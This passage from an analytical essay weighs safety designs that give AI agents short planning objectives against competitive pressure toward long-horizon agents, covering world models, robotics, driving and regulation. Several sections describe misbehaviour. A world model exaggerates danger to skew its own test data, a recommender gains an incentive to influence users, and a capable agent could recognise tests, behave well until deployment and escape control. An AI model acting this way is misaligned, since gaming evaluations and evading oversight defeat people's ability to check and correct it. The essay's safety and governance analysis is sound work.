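*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) reaches a compatible theoretical result. Shallow networks learn systematic rules only if their designers have already divided both the inputs and the outputs correctly. But the modules in that paper are interchangeable and share one loss, whereas a world model has its own prediction loss. That loss pushes it more strongly to specialise, as the test without LeWAM's action branch suggests.

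Planning can also appear in a network that has no planner. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and had neither an explicit world model nor a search procedure. The researchers looked for planning in three steps:

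1. They trained linear probes to read, for each square of the board, whether and in which direction the agent would later push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's internal activity than with the board itself.
2. They watched these predictions change while the agent computed its next move. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.
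3. They altered the internal plans and found that this steered the agent's behaviour.

The agent had therefore learned to search, even though it had no built-in planner. If a similar search formed inside a jointly trained world model or encoder, the explicit planner's horizon H would not limit how far ahead that search went.

Nobody has shown that training produces a hidden planner in an agent that already has an explicit one. Bush's agent had no other way to plan, and a hidden planner adds less alongside an explicit one. Searching ahead could still help a module estimate long-run value more accurately, but it is less useful to a module that only predicts the next latent state.

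### Selection without a gradient

Freezing the world model or training it without rewards prevents the objective from shaping it through gradients. Developers can still shape the model toward the objective by choosing which version to keep. The attack by Lambert and colleagues worked this way, since no reward gradient reached the model. A company would be running a slower search of the same kind if it trained several world models without rewards and kept the one that made its robots most profitable.

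Krueger and colleagues, whose outer loop taught one-step learners to cooperate, call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if training could teach the learner that behaviour, and *pursued* if the learner adopts it. A short-sighted training method can hide an incentive that is still present, and an outer loop can reveal it.

Even selecting world models for accuracy can favour those that influence the world. Suppose a household robot's developers test two world models, each on new data from the rooms its robot visits. Both models have an average error of 1 in tidy rooms and 5 in cluttered ones. Model A's robot visits both kinds equally often, so its average error is 3. Model B exaggerates the danger of clutter, so the planner keeps its robot in tidy rooms and its average error is 1. If the developers choose the model with the lower error, they will choose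 B, which scores better because it influenced which rooms its test data came from. They could avoid this by testing both models on the same fixed set of recordings.

### Tests of separation

Developers can check whether the parts of a finished agent still do separate jobs by changing one part at a time:

| Test | What the developer does | Expected result if the parts are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the cost | Keeps the world model and gives the planner an unrelated goal | The planner handles the new goal about as well as the old one |
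| Swap the model | Keeps the cost and planner and substitutes a simulator or an independently trained model | The agent still pursues the same goal, at least as well if the new model is more accurate |
| Probe for value | Trains a linear probe to read long-run reward from the latent state | The probe does no better than with a model that never received a value loss |
| Vary the deadline | Changes only the costs that come after the deadline | The agent's choices stay the same |

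A distorted model can pass the cost swap. When Eysenbach and colleagues reused their optimistic model for other goals in the grid, the model did not slow learning on dissimilar tasks, and it sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original. Developers should therefore also compare the model's predictions with what really happens, especially for actions the agent rarely takes. The experiments by He and colleagues combine a model swap with this kind of check.

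Probing needs a baseline because ordinary facts about the world often predict value. A robot's distance from its charger is a strong predictor of its future costs, and any good world model will represent that distance. Bush and colleagues handled a similar problem by comparing their probes with ones that read the raw board. They also changed the agent's internal plans to see whether its behaviour changed to match. A developer could likewise alter the part of the latent state that encodes value and check whether the planner's choice changes.

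The deadline test is the most direct test of the short objective. Choosing between the two routes, a three-step planner without a critic picks route A. The developer then raises the cost at step 4 from 10 to 1,000 and retrains the agent. If the agent now picks route B, information about later costs has reached the decision some other way, such as through the encoder, the latent distance or the choice between training runs.

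If the agent still picks route A, the incentive may be hidden from it, or it may have failed to learn the better route. Krueger and colleagues therefore use environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals. The test should cover the whole training process, including any selection between versions of the agent.

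## Competition from agents with longer objectives

A developer whose agent passes these tests still has to sell it. Joint training can improve performance, as it seems to have done for LeWAM, so competition puts pressure on the separation between modules. Customers also want long tasks finished, which puts pressure on the short objective. A design can give in to one pressure and resist the other:

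| | Short objective | Long objective |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained parts | Three-step planner without a critic | HWM's coarse and fine planners |
| One network, or parts trained together | Policy trained with MONA | MuZero |

The safety argument depends on the short objective, so a longer objective defeats it directly. Joint training only makes the objective harder to check.

### Gwern's argument that agents displace tools

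Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares AIs that act on their own with "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. It argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs because they are worth more to customers and because acting makes them more intelligent.

One economic argument for agents with longer objectives is that people want outcomes. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, so an AI that drives the car is worth more than one that displays the route. Requiring human approval for each action also slows a system down. If human review takes half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, even an infinitely fast program would only double the system's speed. Human checks may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partners' mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided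 games from about 2007.

People can still keep some control without approving every action. For example, a trading firm can let a program act alone under an automatic cap on how much it may trade, which adds almost no delay.

The less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that an AI that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth. With random examples it needs roughly a thousand, but if it can pick each example, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about ten. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which reached professional level by imitating human games, then superhuman level by playing against itself.

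But prediction from passive data can still supply most of an agent's knowledge, as internet video did for V-JEPA 2's robot version.

An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. The amount of data also matters for long objectives. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, agents with little data did worse when they planned further ahead, even though they could in principle have ignored the later rewards.

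### What the argument implies for short objectives

A robot that plans five steps ahead is already an agent in Gwern's sense. It acts without waiting for a person, so the argument about slow overseers doesn't apply to it.

An agent with a longer objective can have an advantage in exploration. Suppose a delivery robot could spend 60 seconds trying an unfamiliar corridor that would save it 10 seconds on every later trip. It would recover the lost time after six later trips, but an agent whose objective ends with the present trip will never try the corridor. The developer could send the robot exploring during training, or reward new experiences immediately, as LeCun's curiosity term does. A rival with a longer objective would explore without either measure.

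YouTube gained from giving its recommendation system a longer objective. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk that Gwern cites, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The gain came from taking into account the later effects of each recommendation, including the chance to "lead the users toward a different state". This also gave the system an incentive to influence people.

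### Reliability, certification and liability

Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many agents failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Eric Drexler, however, argued in 2019 that AI tools for narrow domains would outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

Long objectives are harder to test. A developer can watch 100 runs of a ten-second task in about 17 minutes, but 100 runs of a 30-day task on one machine take more than eight years. Simulation could shorten this, but *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, concludes that learned world models still reproduce long sequences of events less well than traditional simulators. Only six of the 163 papers that presented a working system offered a way to look up the state of objects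 or physical parameters while the model ran. A certifier needs this information to check whether a simulated robot hit a simulated person.

Liability can also favour the short objective, if the owner has to pay for accidents. Suppose an agent with a long objective earns €200 a day more than one with a short objective, but causes an extra €1 million accident every 4,000 days. The accidents cost an average of €250 a day, so an owner who pays for all the damage will choose the short objective, but one who pays for only half will choose the long one. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls for agreement on baseline responsibilities for each party in an agent's life cycle. Without such an agreement, the developer, the owner and the user may each expect somebody else to pay.

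These replies are strongest where failures are visible and quickly traced to a machine. They are weaker for agents that write software or give advice, because the damage can appear much later and have several causes.

### Robotics

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA model. According to a Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, across more than 200 real tasks such as serving food with tongs and tying bows on gift boxes.

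A humanoid robot also used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the tasks or the speed of the line.

Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the overall workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA model, controlled the arms and hands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists tool orchestration among that model's main improvements, and here the VLA model is one of the tools. The system has separate levels, but its overall objective is not short, because the upper model pursues the whole job. It resembles a hierarchical planner with a language model at the top and a trained policy at the bottom.

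General language models can also control robots directly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But together the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

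How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the developer connects the two. In tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that a stricter division of labour worked poorly in a test with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it chose from a list of ready-made movements. When it worked from camera images and controlled the movements more directly, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, at about $5 per attempt. A conventional control system succeeded 30% of the time on that harder test.

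| Approach | Result | What supplies the long-range goal |
|---|---|---|
| World-model planner (HWM) | Moved a cup in 70% of trials with a real arm | Goal picture and coarse planner |
| VLA model (Gemini Robotics 2.5) | 96% at sorting car parts on production lines | A second model that tracks the workflow |
| General language model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 61% over ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | The same language model |

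The tasks differ too much to rank the approaches by these figures. HWM's comparison with two VLA models on the same robot was too uneven to rank them either. In late 2026 the VLA models have the stronger commercial position. Google's robotics partners have access to Gemini Robotics 2.5, and Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a partnership to put Gemini Robotics models on its Atlas humanoids. AMI Labs has revealed too little about its technology for a comparison.

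The market is still young enough to change. Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots rose by almost 300% in the first half of 2026, but fewer than a fifth went into production settings, according to *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Leading VLA models score above 97% on a standard benchmark with fixed scenes, but one scored only 53.9% on a benchmark with more varied scenes. World-model planners might become more competitive in varied scenes if their predictions hold up better in unfamiliar places. They could also be used as a component of VLA systems, since using a world model to rank a VLA model's proposals raised the VLA model's success rate in simulation.

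### Driving

Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 is a driving model with 10 billion parameters that reasons about unfamiliar situations and shows its reasoning steps. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*, a news digest, reported plans to put the technology on the road with Mercedes-Benz in the first quarter of 2026. In January 2026, Nvidia described the system as an end-to-end network that does the main driving, with a conventional driving system running in parallel as a safety check.

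Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a different mixture in December 2025. It trains its driving model end to end, but the model still outputs explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which a separate layer can use to check the planned path. Both companies have made their driving systems less modular but kept a separate check.

A short check works well for cars because stopping is usually safe. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 5 seconds, after 75 metres. If the checker approves only paths that leave room to stop within the clear road ahead, it can prevent collisions with stationary obstacles by looking about five seconds ahead. This requirement is a terminal constraint, as used in model-predictive control, and it applies no matter how far ahead the driving network plans.

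Driving also creates little pressure to replace a short objective with a longer one. A navigation program chooses the route, so the objective of the part that steers needs to cover only the next few seconds and include some measure of progress along the route. A company that ran a fleet would have more use for a long objective, for example to decide where empty taxis should wait, but it could give that job to a separate scheduling program.

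### Industrial control

Factories still use model-predictive control partly because engineers often have good equations for processes such as distillation, and they can use stability proofs to determine when a short planning window is enough. The controller can also enforce temperature and pressure limits directly, and it runs on cheap chips. A learned agent would have to outperform a system that already works, and testing the agent in a plant is risky because one bad experiment can ruin equipment.

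A controller would often gain nothing from a longer window. If a distillation column settles within an hour of any adjustment, a two-hour window already covers nearly all the effects of the controller's actions. People and other programs handle the longer-term goals. A planning department decides which products to make this month, an optimisation program turns that plan into target temperatures every few hours, and the controller keeps the column at those targets.

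Short-horizon controllers have remained in use through decades of competition as the bottom layer of systems with long-range goals. Their continued use in that role does not show that a company would accept a short objective for the whole plant.

### Software and office work

Language-model agents face the strongest demand for long tasks. *AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 report, estimated that the length of task they can complete was doubling every seven months. At that pace, the task length measured for software in May 2026, roughly sixteen hours, would have doubled by December.

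Other measurements support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026) places GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of long office projects. Under the usual Elo formula, Astra's work would win about 63% of comparisons with Sol's. On a test of business workflows, Astra scored 69% and Sol scored 60%.

Competition is also reducing the time agents spend waiting for people, as Gwern predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, the model goes ahead on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits for the user before making consequential decisions.

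Agents still fail on some very long projects. R&D World describes a study in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. The agents reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, had trouble using reviewers' feedback, and produced papers that reviewers rejected.

Computer-use agents gained little from a separate world model when researchers tested planners such as WebDreamer. A capable language model can instead build a model of its surroundings as it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, partly in a notation it had invented. The same network wrote down the rules, made the plans and chose the moves, so a developer could not limit the planning horizon by changing one setting.

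An agent that can finish a long task does not necessarily have a long objective. But an obvious way for a company to train an agent for long tasks is to reward it for the result of the whole task. As tasks grow from minutes to weeks, so does the period over which outcomes shape training.

### Is a short objective good enough?

A developer could avoid this by dividing a long task into short ones. Suppose a sixteen-hour project consists of sixteen one-hour steps, and an agent completes each step correctly 96% of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, the agent finishes it 52% of the time. If someone checks each step and lets the agent retry a failed step once, the success rate rises to 97%. If the checks miss half the failures, it rises only to 71%.

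Agents with short objectives are therefore competitive where steps are easy to define and mistakes are easy to spot. Software development often meets both conditions, because automatic tests can check each piece. Running a company does not, since nobody can tell after an hour whether a hiring decision was right.

Carlsmith argues that agents with short-range objectives can do much of the work of making AI safe, such as finding bugs in code, running short experiments, testing security and writing research papers under supervision. He also expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly short, which may leave little time for projects that take decades.

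The six-day research runs support both sides. The agents persisted with weak ideas, and a supervisor who checked their work every few hours could have stopped them. But it is hard to check quickly whether a hypothesis is promising, and choosing one is probably the most valuable step. If people have to do that step, they again limit how fast the research can go.

Carlsmith accepts that supervised short-term systems may be less competitive than agents trained directly on long-term goals, and thinks people may well build such agents anyway. The safest designs have the largest competitive disadvantage. Michael Cohen, who helped design the boxed agent BoMAI, told the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024 that confining an agent to a sealed room would be inconvenient for some applications, because it could not interact with the economy at high frequency. MONA is easier to deploy, but it misses any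 good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise.

A company could accept these losses if its customers valued safety enough, or if every competitor had to accept them too.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes a law that would bind every competitor. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The law would forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

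They want a ban because they think tests can't establish that such an agent is safe. Giving a capable agent a real chance to escape human control is too dangerous, and if the chance is fake, the agent may recognise the test and behave well until deployment. Cohen pointed out on the podcast that years of successful tests on weaker agents would not help, because the method would fail as soon as an agent could recognise the test.

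The law would need a way to measure an agent's capability before anyone builds it. Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the computing power and training required to produce them. Systems below that level would be exempt, and so would pure imitations of human behaviour, which Cohen does not expect to pursue goals in radically superhuman ways. He admits the boundary would be crude and would cover some harmless systems. For other countries, he proposes treaties with verification, or limits on access to the necessary hardware.

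Later policy proposals have mostly asked for measurement and disclosure instead. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR asked the US government to lead in creating standards for when and how developers should measure dangerous capabilities, including long-horizon autonomy. The think tank IFP proposes 23 measures to prepare for automated AI research, starting with transparency, and wants to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI capabilities. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. *Position* (2025) does call for regulation, but regulation based on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously.

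Regulating agents by the number of actions they take without supervision would treat agents with short-range objectives differently than a ban on long-term planners would. Regulators would pay more attention to a cleaning robot that has a five-step objective but takes thousands of unsupervised actions than to a long-term planner that produces a single document, even though the document could contain a ten-year plan to gain power.

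Cohen and colleagues' definition is based on how the agent ranks plans, so it matches the objective horizon better than any limit on rollouts would. A capable three-step planner with no critic would not be banned, but adding a critic and a discount factor close to 1 might bring it under the ban. The word "designed" leaves a gap, however, because a company that trains many agents with short objectives and keeps the most profitable ones may end up with a long-term planner that nobody designed.

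Companies could also split a long-term planner into several products, such as a robot, a language model that picks the robot's subgoals and a scheduling program. A regulator who examined each product separately could approve all three, so the inspection would have to cover the system the customer assembles from them.
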